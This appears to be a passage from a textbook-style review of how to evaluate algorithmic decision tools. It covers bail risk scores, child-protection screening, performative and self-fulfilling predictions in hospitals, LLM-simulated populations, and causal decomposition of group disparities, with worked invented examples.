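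In the real court, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 points. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

This result requires random assignment. Without it, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because some outcomes are missing. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, the share was still at least 87%. The results were similar when they considered missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately. The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Where judges may pursue other goals,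 a higher misconduct rate wouldn't necessarily mean worse decisions.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing every defendant would lower the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. Total misconduct would still rise, from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, because the judges had released only 83% of defendants.

### Showing the score to a judge at random

All the judges in that study could see the algorithm's scores, so the study doesn't show how seeing them affects decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system based on age, criminal history and current charges. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for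 the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A separate framework turns these into a recommendation about bail.

Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The preliminary data cover 1,891 first arrests and one judge. The table gives percentages calculated from the trial's counts. A signature bond is a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

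| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bail (about $1,000 or less) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

On average, showing the PSA made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did. But an average could hide a useful effect if the PSA made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. Imai and colleagues therefore divided defendants into three groups. Safe defendants would not commit misconduct whether detained or released, preventable ones would do so only if released, and risky ones would do so either way. The effect on decisions in preventable cases is

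E[D(shown) − D(not shown) | Y¹ = 0, Y⁰ = 1]

D is now 1 if the judge detains the defendant, and Y¹ and Y⁰ are the outcomes with and without detention. A helpful score would make this effect positive and the corresponding effect for safe defendants negative.

Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to. But if the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and detention never causes misconduct, researchers can infer the direction of the effect from the trial. A fall in misconduct when the judge sees the PSA would mean that he detained more of the preventable cases. Estimating the size of the effect also requires assuming that there is no unmeasured confounding. But the judge read police accounts of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job or family, and the data don't include this information. Imai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with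 different amounts of unmeasured confounding. The results were mostly similar, though those for women became very uncertain.

The main analysis used the three levels of bail instead of detention. For missed court dates, it classified 67% of defendants as safe and 13% as preventable with some amount of cash bail. The other 20% would miss court even with the larger bail, which is possible because defendants who pay go free. Giving the judge the PSA had little overall effect on bail decisions in any group, for either missed court dates or new crimes. There was weak evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women regardless of risk, and stricter with men at risk of committing a violent crime.

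The raw numbers don't clearly show a benefit for violent crime. The violent crime rate was 1.1 percentage points higher when the judge saw the PSA, though a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. If real, it would imply that the PSA made decisions more lenient in preventable cases, while the statistical model suggests the opposite. Imai and colleagues also found that a signature bond was the best decision for the vast majority of defendants, unless misconduct was considered much worse than unnecessary harshness, so the PSA's recommendations may be too severe.

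### Judge alone, judge with the score, and score alone

A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024), compares the accuracy of a judge alone, a judge with an algorithm, and an algorithm alone. Cash bail counts as correct if the defendant would have committed misconduct without it. That outcome is missing for everyone who received cash bail, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the judge's accuracy with and without the PSA.

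In the trial's preliminary counts for missed court dates, 23.1% of defendants in the group without the PSA received a signature bond and missed court, and 51.6% received one and appeared. With the PSA, these figures were 23.3% and 51.1%. Because the groups were formed at random, the share of people who would appear on a signature bond should be the same in both. If fewer of them received one, more must have received cash bail unnecessarily. Based on the unrounded figures, the PSA therefore added about 0.2 percentage points of mistaken leniency and 0.6 points of unnecessary bail, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

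This estimate is very imprecise. A rough 95% interval from the same counts runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7. Ben-Michael reports that the PSA didn't improve the judge's accuracy, but a trial of this size could have missed a modest improvement.

Evaluating an algorithm that decides alone is harder because it would give signature bonds to some people who received cash bail from the judge. Ben-Michael finds that replacing the judge with the PSA or a large language model would have made decisions less accurate.

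Differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that an algorithm beat 90% of judges. The studies used different scores in different courts, and the one judge in Wisconsin may have been better than most. They also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. An algorithm that replaces a judge also has its own level of strictness, and a strict one will impose a lot of unnecessary bail if most defendants are safe.

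In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. But explicit recommendations can matter more in marginal cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A simulation that changes the recommendation but keeps the judges' old decisions would miss this effect.

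### Safe policy learning

The Dane County trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA, but not its contents. The PSA's rules are fixed, so a defendant gets the flag if and only if they have four or more points for violence. Overlap therefore fails completely for any change to the threshold. As in the earlier hospital example, where doctors had treated every severe patient, the data alone aren't enough to predict what a different rule would do.

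Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, deal with this by calculating a range of possible results for each new rule. They then choose the rule with the best worst case:

choose π to maximise min [V(π, m) − V(current rule)], over every outcome model m that fits the data and the assumptions

Here a higher value V is better. Keeping the current rule always gives a difference of zero, so the method changes the rule only if the new rule's worst case is at least as good as the current rule.

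The range has to come from an assumption about how quickly the effect can change as point totals rise. Among defendants without the flag, the estimated effect of showing the PSA on violent crime differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between neighbouring totals. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that the effect would also change slowly at higher totals if defendants there didn't have the flag. In one version, they allowed three times the largest observed difference, or 4.8 percentage points between neighbouring totals. The effect for someone with five points would then be within 9.6 percentage points of the effect for someone with three, before allowing for sampling error.

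The same approach can't evaluate adding flags. Among defendants with the flag, the estimated effect jumped by 43.3 percentage points between five and six points. The assumption allows changes three times that large, or 130 percentage points, so it rules out almost nothing about how a flag would affect people with fewer than four points.

The method supported raising the threshold from four points to six, which would remove 95% of the flags. This result held even with ten times the observed change, as long as a new violent crime counted as no more than seven times as bad as a flag. At three times the observed change, the method returned to the original threshold once a new violent crime counted as 13 times as bad. This is probably because showing the PSA raised the use of cash bail by more than 30 percentage points among people with more than four points, without a matching fall in violent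 crime among those with exactly five.

Choosing the cost ratio is a moral decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half of respondents thought being assaulted was as bad as spending between five days and six months in detention. That would make an assault between one-sixth and six times as bad as a month in detention, and the threshold should rise for any ratio in that range. But a flag is usually less harmful than a month in detention, so the appropriate ratio could be higher.

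A second analysis kept the threshold but changed the points. The resulting rule put less weight on prior violent convictions and on whether the current charge was violent, but it matched the original rule once a violent crime was treated as 14 times as bad as a flag. This analysis assumed that the effects of different risk factors simply add up. Ben-Michael and colleagues found some evidence that they don't, and a more flexible model did not support changing the rule.

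The data provided almost no information about the scores for missing court and for new crimes. Each score has six levels, so even if their effects are additive, analysts would need to see all six among people who share a given characteristic. The bail recommendations had a similar problem. The framework never recommends a signature bond when either score is above four, and in the small region where comparison was possible, only three cases had a new-crime score of three and a cash bail recommendation.

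The method therefore left these parts unchanged. They may still work badly, because a method designed to secure a good worst case will keep a bad rule when there isn't enough evidence to replace it. Even the case for fewer flags is weaker than it first appears, because it counts the flag itself as a harm, while most of the harm comes from the judge's response. When Ben-Michael and colleagues counted harm from the judge's decisions instead, the results were too uncertain to support any change. The safety guarantee also depends on the assumptions about effects, and the main threshold analysis used a confidence level of only 80%.

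### Counterfactual risk scores in child protection

Child protection agencies must decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. Such a score can go wrong in the same way as the pneumonia model if past help kept some high-risk children safe. The next table uses invented numbers for three groups of families.

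| Invented figures | Share helped | Harm without help | Harm with help | Harm in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| Group C | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A model trained on the records would rank Group A as the safest, although its children face the greatest danger if the agency does nothing. Coston and colleagues (2020) developed counterfactual risk scores to address this problem. Such a score estimates the risk under a specified baseline action, in this case no intervention:

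P(Y⁰ = 1 | X)

The agency would estimate this from families it didn't help and use the result for all families with the same recorded features X. Group A would then come first, with a risk of 40%.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* points out that the method of Coston and colleagues assumes no unmeasured confounding. But a hotline worker may have heard how frightened the caller sounded, which the records wouldn't show. If workers tended to leave Group A families alone when the caller seemed unsure, the true risk without help would be above 40%. In that situation, the paper calculates bounds instead of a single number. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range of possible results when a decision maker knows more than the algorithm.

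Harm is also hard to measure, because maltreatment enters the records only when somebody notices it, and an investigation brings more people into contact with the family. Recorded maltreatment could therefore rise even as actual harm falls. Researchers could use the Dane County design to test a hotline score by showing staff the score for a random half of reports, but they would need an outcome that depends less on the agency's decisions, such as hospital treatment for injuries.

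### Predicting risk or guiding help

Barabas and colleagues argue that risk tools should guide help instead of predicting who is dangerous. For example, a counterfactual risk score ranks Group C of the invented families above Group B, even though help halves the risk in Group B and makes no difference to Group C. The agency needs to know the effect of helping, which depends on both Y⁰ and Y¹. Imai and colleagues note that Coston and colleagues consider only Y⁰.

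The bail data provide some indirect support for this argument. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm were much more likely than the others to order treatment for substance abuse or mental health counselling. They attribute these judges' success to better use of information the algorithm didn't have. But treatment may itself reduce misconduct, in which case some of these judges were better at helping defendants rather than at predicting their behaviour. Comparing misconduct at the same release rate can't separate the two explanations.

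However, a tool for deciding whom to help is much harder to build than one that predicts risk. In the invented agency, only 10% of Group B families received help, so there would be little evidence of whether it works for them. The agency would also need separate estimates for each service it offers. Courts also have to decide whom to detain, and they can't do that just from an estimate of how much counselling would help.

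Risk scores can still be useful for allocating help. If a child has a 2% risk of harm without intervention, no service can lower that risk by more than two percentage points. An agency could therefore use a counterfactual risk score, which estimates the risk without intervention, to rule out families who have little to gain. If there were then too few places for the remaining families, the agency could assign the places by lottery and learn which families the service helps.

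## Simulating how people and institutions respond

Off-policy evaluation changes the action each case receives and assumes that everything else stays as it was in the records. That assumption can fail when people see a model's output and act on it. Suppose a navigation app uses last month's traffic to predict that a bridge will be ten minutes faster than a tunnel. If every driver takes the bridge because of that prediction, the bridge jams and the prediction is wrong.

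### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative published forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose that when the app predicts a delay of ŷ minutes on the bridge, the actual delay is

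y = 30 − 0.5ŷ

If drivers see a forecast of no delay, so many of them take the road that they wait 30 minutes. If the forecast is 30 minutes, enough drivers stay away that the rest wait 15. A forecast of 20 minutes, however, comes true. At least one forecast will always come true if forecasts and outcomes share the same bounded range and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In their framework the data come from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

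PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore describes the problem as a distribution shift that the model's own deployment causes.

The usual response to a distribution shift is to retrain the model. If the app first predicts no delay, it observes 30 minutes. It then predicts 30 and observes 15, predicts 15 and observes 22.5, and so on, halving its distance from 20 each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down like this if

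ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the error bends upwards around its minimum, and β measures how much the error's slope changes when the data change. For the bridge, with squared error, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, ε would be 1.5 and each retraining would overshoot by more than the last.

A model that retraining leaves unchanged is performatively stable, but it isn't necessarily good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model even when a different one would do better. They also point out that a model can lower performative risk either by fitting current behaviour more closely or by steering people, through its deployment, towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

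Steering could be dangerous in a hospital. The best single forecast for a group of patients with survival rate p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so a model that causes survival to fall from 50% to 20% can reduce its expected error from 0.25 to 0.16.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients without appearing less accurate. Suppose a hospital has always treated everyone with a certain disease, and that groups A and B each have 100 patients. The treatment becomes scarce, so the hospital reserves it for patients with a predicted survival above 60%. Group A keeps the treatment and group B loses it.

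| Invented figures | Survival in A | Survival in B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After the model | 70% | 20% | 0.75 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates outcomes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because 30 more of every 100 people in group B die, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the deployment was a success.

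The formal result covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the new rule treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the rule treats the group with the better forecast and the treatment makes neither group worse off, the AUC can't fall. The rule harms patients if it withdraws a treatment that would have helped them. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the old records, so excellent validation results don't rule out harm. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, some harmful rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

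Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to cancer patients with longer expected survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but respond better to radiation, so the rule treats the wrong patients. Real scores can guide treatment in a similar way, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The researchers don't present evidence that this score has harmed anyone.

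In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so people can tell from the change in AUC whether the rule helped or harmed, but only if they know the earlier practice.

| The model directs treatment to | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
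| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to check past deployments, not as a plan for new ones. It also wouldn't apply to most hospitals, where doctors already treat some patients and not others.

A check of calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, would show that something had changed in group B, since the model predicted 50% survival and only 20% survived. But the model would also have failed this check if a new rule had raised survival to 80%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if the rule changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference, so perfect calibration after deployment is a sign that the model didn't help anyone.

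Retraining can hide the harm. The retrained model correctly predicts 20% survival for untreated patients in group B, which seems to justify not treating them. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, and the hospital offers ECMO only when predicted survival is above 10%. Such patients go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts 0% survival. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records wouldn't show it.

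*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prophecy can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a patient would have died with or without treatment, withholding it does not harm her, but doctors still can't find out whether the forecast was right.

### Alerts that look wrong because they work

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

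Suppose the alert goes off when predicted risk is above 30%, and 100 patients each have a 40% risk of low blood pressure without extra treatment. If treatment halves that risk, 20 of them develop low blood pressure instead of 40. The model appears to overstate risk by a factor of two because the treatment prompted by its alerts prevented 20 cases. If the hospital switched the model off as inaccurate and the extra treatment stopped, 40 of the next 100 such patients would develop low blood pressure.

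Retraining doesn't fix this either. The retrained model predicts a 20% risk, so the alert stops, doctors stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 patients develop low blood pressure. The next retraining brings the alert back. No single forecast for these patients can come true, because any forecast above 30% leads to a rate of 20% and any lower forecast leads to a rate of 40%. The argument from 1954 doesn't apply because the outcome rate jumps at the threshold.

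Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. With the alert, for example, a model could give half of these patients a forecast just above 30% and the other half a forecast just below it. Half would then get the treatment, 30% overall would develop low blood pressure, and the forecasts would be right on average. But keeping the model accurate in this way would leave 50 patients without a treatment that works.

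### Monitoring when treatment responds to the model

A hospital that stores only forecasts and outcomes can't distinguish a useful alert from a bad one, so it should also record what doctors did. An event rate of 20% is consistent with a successful model if doctors acted on nearly every alert, but it means the model overstated the risk if they ignored nearly all of them. For this reason, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. When doctors act on only some alerts, comparing the patients they acted on with those they didn't is less informative, because doctors may ignore alerts for patients who look well.

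Another remedy is to predict risk under a stated treatment, as counterfactual risk scores do. For group B, the model would forecast 50% survival with treatment and 20% without. The hospital then compares each patient's outcome with the forecast for the care that patient received. A change in who gets treated no longer makes the model look better or worse, as long as there is no unmeasured confounding.

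However, this hospital used to treat everyone, so overlap failed. The 20% figure would have had to come from a trial or from hospitals with different practices.

Randomising access to the model avoids both problems. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or units have access to the model and the others don't. Patients in the comparison group still receive ordinary care, because the trial withholds only the forecast. This is usually easier to justify than randomising treatment, at least while nobody knows whether the model helps. It also avoids the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison, which is that other things may have changed at the same time.

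Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can be expensive, slow or unethical, and that a model may be out of date by the time the results arrive. If a trial shows that an alert saves lives, withholding it from future patients also becomes hard to defend.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests an easier measure for retraining, which is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also suggests identifying patients whose doctors had no access to the prediction or treated them despite a prediction of a poor outcome. In the ECMO example, only those patients could show that the forecast was too pessimistic. But doctors probably override a poor forecast most often for patients who seem stronger than their records suggest.

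### Simulated populations

Monitoring starts after deployment, but researchers can simulate people beforehand to anticipate how they will respond. In an agent-based model, each simulated person follows stated rules and reacts to the others.

Suppose a town of 100 households receives a flood warning. The first household leaves immediately, the second leaves once one other has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on, until everyone has left. If the second household instead waits for two others, only the first household leaves, even though the average number of departures that households wait for has risen by just 0.01. A prediction of the evacuation could therefore be wrong even if it were based on an almost perfect survey of the town.

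Researchers can also build such agents by giving a language model a description of a person and asking how that person would respond, instead of writing rules. They usually check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones, but a simulation can get the answers roughly right and still be badly wrong about the effect of a message. If support for a measure is 60 without the message and 62 with it, a simulation that gives 59 and 64 is close on both numbers but makes the effect 5 points instead of 2. A simulation that gives 40 and 42 gets the effect right even though both numbers are far too low.

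Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an experiment on 11 climate-related interventions with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action, all on 100-point scales. Li and Ji compared the models with two ordinary regressions trained on human responses.

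| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in individual responses | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 and 23.7 points |
| Average error in treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The simulated people were almost as realistic as the regressions' predictions, but their errors in treatment effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

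Giving the models examples of answers from similar people produced the lowest error in individual responses, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, this error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points in one model.

Li and Ji think the models infer behaviour too directly from attitudes. Belief and action correlated at 0.11 among real participants and at 0.39 among participants simulated by one of the models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the lowest error in treatment effects raised the correlation to 0.75. The three models were small and old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

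Newer models do seem to be good at a related task, forecasting a study's treatment effects directly instead of simulating its participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the effects. To prevent the models from recalling the answers, she used studies whose results first became public after the models' training data ended.

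The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that half of people have. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The model's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that benchmark and 0.040 for always guessing zero. The model's advantage is substantial, but the low error from always guessing zero shows that most of the effects were small. The models' 80% intervals contained the true result about 80% of the time.

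The two studies used different models and experiments, so they don't show that direct forecasts beat simulated people. Vivalt's results also depend on detailed plans. Forecasts were more accurate when the plans were longer, so an agency with only a rough idea for a programme should expect larger errors.

Even a perfect forecast of a trial's results can miss spillover. A training course might help 500 people in a trial, but if every jobseeker took it, they would compete for the same jobs, and the benefit could be much smaller.

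### Searching for sets of public policies

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for public policies that might reduce three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Lay people had proposed measures against each harm, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

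The method begins with three short stories about a harm, set about five years in the future. A language model rewrites each story as if a given set of measures were in force. A second step uses a language model to rate how severe the harm is in each version and how many people it affects, both on five-point scales. The total score is

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the fall in rated harm, C is the cost of the measures as judged by the research team, and D is how much lay people wanted them. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. A genetic algorithm then searches for high-scoring sets of measures. It starts with a random collection of sets, combines the better ones, makes occasional random changes and repeats.

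With equal weights, the search usually recommended one measure, and rated severity fell by 1.28 points. When only harm counted, it recommended an average of 11 measures, and severity fell by 1.76 points. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the first measure or two. Ignoring cost also led the search to recommend measures that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible.

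These scores measure perceived harm, as Barnett and colleagues say clearly, and not actual harm. They are a model's estimate of how severe lay people would find a story that a language model wrote assuming the measures were in force. If disclosure rules restore trust in the news in that story, the score improves whether or not real disclosure rules would do so.

Perceived harm is hard to estimate. In the larger of their two sets of ratings, agreement between lay raters was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a separate test set of 18 stories, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. But these correlations are for whole stories, while the search relies on differences in ratings between two versions of a story. Li and Ji's results are a good reason to test those differences separately.

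The study does show how strongly the recommendations depend on the weights, and it can produce a shortlist for people to discuss. One run cost between $60 and $180. The stories may still leave out how institutions adapt. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) lists ways this can happen, including organised groups capturing a programme, firms gaming its rules and burdens shifting to people less able to bear them. For example, a publisher could comply with a disclosure rule by putting the same vague notice on every article. Shu's simulator scores well at flagging such risks, but the test used cases coded for that paper and did not check the results against real outcomes.

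### Conditions for using simulated people

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that language-model simulations shouldn't inform consequential public decisions unless they meet three preconditions.

1. Nobody should treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs. The historical data that would normally validate such a simulation may themselves reflect discrimination, so Luo and colleagues want developers to check it against what the communities report and to disclose what it can't capture.
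2. Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and they should have a formal chance to dispute its results.
3. Nobody should simulate without accountability. The public record should name who made each important choice, someone other than the commissioning party should control validation, and affected people should have a way to challenge the simulation's use.

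Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish reports on how they built and validated a simulation and how others have used it, partly because they worry that an accurate simulation can be dangerous. A model of how immigrants respond to support services could help an agency improve those services, but it could also help a government plan deportations.

The three preconditions do more to make a simulation legitimate than to make it accurate. Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That standard seems too strict for untried policies, because people can also mispredict their own responses. A simulation could meet all three preconditions and still get the effect of a new benefit wrong.

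Simulations are easier to justify when they are used to find possibilities that people can check in other ways. Luo and colleagues give the example of simulating the crowd at a large event to find weaknesses in an evacuation plan. If simulated people get stuck at a narrow exit, the organisers can measure the real one. A false alarm takes them an afternoon to check, and they don't need to know the exact probability of a crush to widen the exit. But if the simulation finds no problem, the plan may still be unsafe.

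Luo and colleagues warn that once a provisional simulation enters the policy record, policymakers may later treat it as an established baseline. An agency that uses a simulation to generate ideas should therefore record which ideas it has tested and keep the simulated effect sizes out of its budget estimates.

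## Tracing a disparity between groups to its causes

An agency that uses a model often has to explain why its scores differ between groups. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud score averages ten points higher for applicants born abroad than for other applicants. The model may use birthplace itself, something that birthplace affects, or something that differs between the two groups for other reasons. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the agency can't tell from the size of the gap which one is right.

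### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide a gap between groups according to the paths in a causal graph. The direct part runs from group membership to the decision, the indirect part runs through mediators, and the spurious part runs through confounders. "Spurious" here means only that group membership doesn't cause this part of the gap, and the people affected still get higher scores.

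Suppose the agency's formula is

Y = 2G + 5M + 3Z

where G is 1 for applicants born abroad and 0 for everyone else, M is the number of documents missing from the application, and Z is how many decades younger than 70 the applicant is. Being born abroad raises M by 1, because foreign records are harder to obtain. Applicants born abroad are also ten years younger on average, but being born abroad didn't make them younger. The table moves from one group's average to the other's in three steps.

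| Invented averages | G | M | Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants born in the country | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| The same people, if the formula treated them as born abroad | 1 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| The same people, if they also had the missing documents that come with being born abroad | 1 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Applicants born abroad | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 |

The gap of ten points is therefore 2 direct, 5 indirect and 3 spurious. In general, let M(g) be the value the mediator would take if group membership were g, and let Y(g, M(g′)) be the score if the formula used g while the mediator stayed at its value under g′. Then

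direct = E[Y(1, M(0)) | G = 0] − E[Y(0, M(0)) | G = 0]

indirect = E[Y(1, M(1)) | G = 0] − E[Y(1, M(0)) | G = 0]

spurious = E[Y(1, M(1)) | G = 1] − E[Y(1, M(1)) | G = 0]

Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the observed gap, E[Y | G = 1] − E[Y | G = 0]. Published versions often define the indirect and spurious parts in the opposite direction and subtract them.

Nobody is both born abroad and in possession of the documents they would have had otherwise, so Y(1, M(0)) is a counterfactual. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a formula that, in this notation, computes such terms from records:

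E[Y(g, M(g′)) | G = g″] = Σ E[Y | g, m, z] P(m | g′, z) P(z | g″), summed over m and z

This requires a correct causal graph. Z has to include every confounder that links group membership to the documents or the score, and no unrecorded factor can affect both the documents and the score. Overlap also has to hold. If every applicant born abroad had a document missing, the records couldn't show how the agency would score such an applicant with complete papers. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that the more closely an analyst focuses on small groups or individuals, the more likely it is that the records alone won't be enough.

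The division can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the formula had an extra term, G × M, so that missing documents counted for more when the applicant was born abroad. The gap would then be 12 points. Changing G before M gives 3 direct points and 6 indirect ones, while changing M before G gives 4 and 5. Both answers are valid, because the extra point exists only when both G and M have changed.

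### Remedies and legitimate paths

The agency can remove the two direct points by deleting the birthplace term from its formula, but it has to keep the other weights fixed. A model retrained without birthplace could restore part of that term's effect by giving missing documents more weight, since missing documents are more common among applicants born abroad.

To reduce the five indirect points, the agency could accept other kinds of evidence, request foreign records itself, or give missing documents less weight if they turn out to be a weak predictor of fraud. The three spurious points would remain because they come from age. Dropping age would remove them, but the score would become less accurate if younger applicants commit more fraud.

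Which of these changes the agency should make is a moral question, and partly a legal one. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, connect the direct part to the doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using a protected attribute such as race in a decision. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that harm a protected group, but may allow them when necessary to the business.

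At Berkeley, for example, the graduate admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women, partly because men and women applied to different departments. A causal analysis can estimate how much of the gap this explains, but it can't show whether the university may accept that part or should instead ask why the departments that women preferred had fewer places. Someone has to make that value judgement, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) considers it an advantage of causal language that it makes such judgements more explicit.

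People also disagree about whether the spurious part of a disparity counts as discrimination. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that causal definitions of fairness permit it, because group membership doesn't cause it. Zhang and Bareinboim argue that it can be discrimination. In their invented example, education reduces religious participation, so religious applicants tend to have less education. A company that hires only people with more education therefore hires far fewer believers, yet every standard measure of the causal effect of religion is zero. A court that looked only at causal effects would never consider whether the job requires that education.

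### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to the other group and had everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. The fraud score does not meet this standard, because an applicant born abroad would have scored seven points lower if born in the country, two from the direct effect of birthplace and five from its effect through documents. The applicant's age would have been the same, so a score can meet the standard and still leave the three-point gap that comes from age.

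The agency could meet it by counting only the missing documents that birthplace doesn't explain:

Y = 5(M − G) + 3Z

The averages are now 11 and 14. But the formula uses birthplace again, which the law on disparate treatment may forbid. Removing an indirect effect this way therefore conflicts with the simplest rule for avoiding a direct effect, which is to leave birthplace out of the formula.

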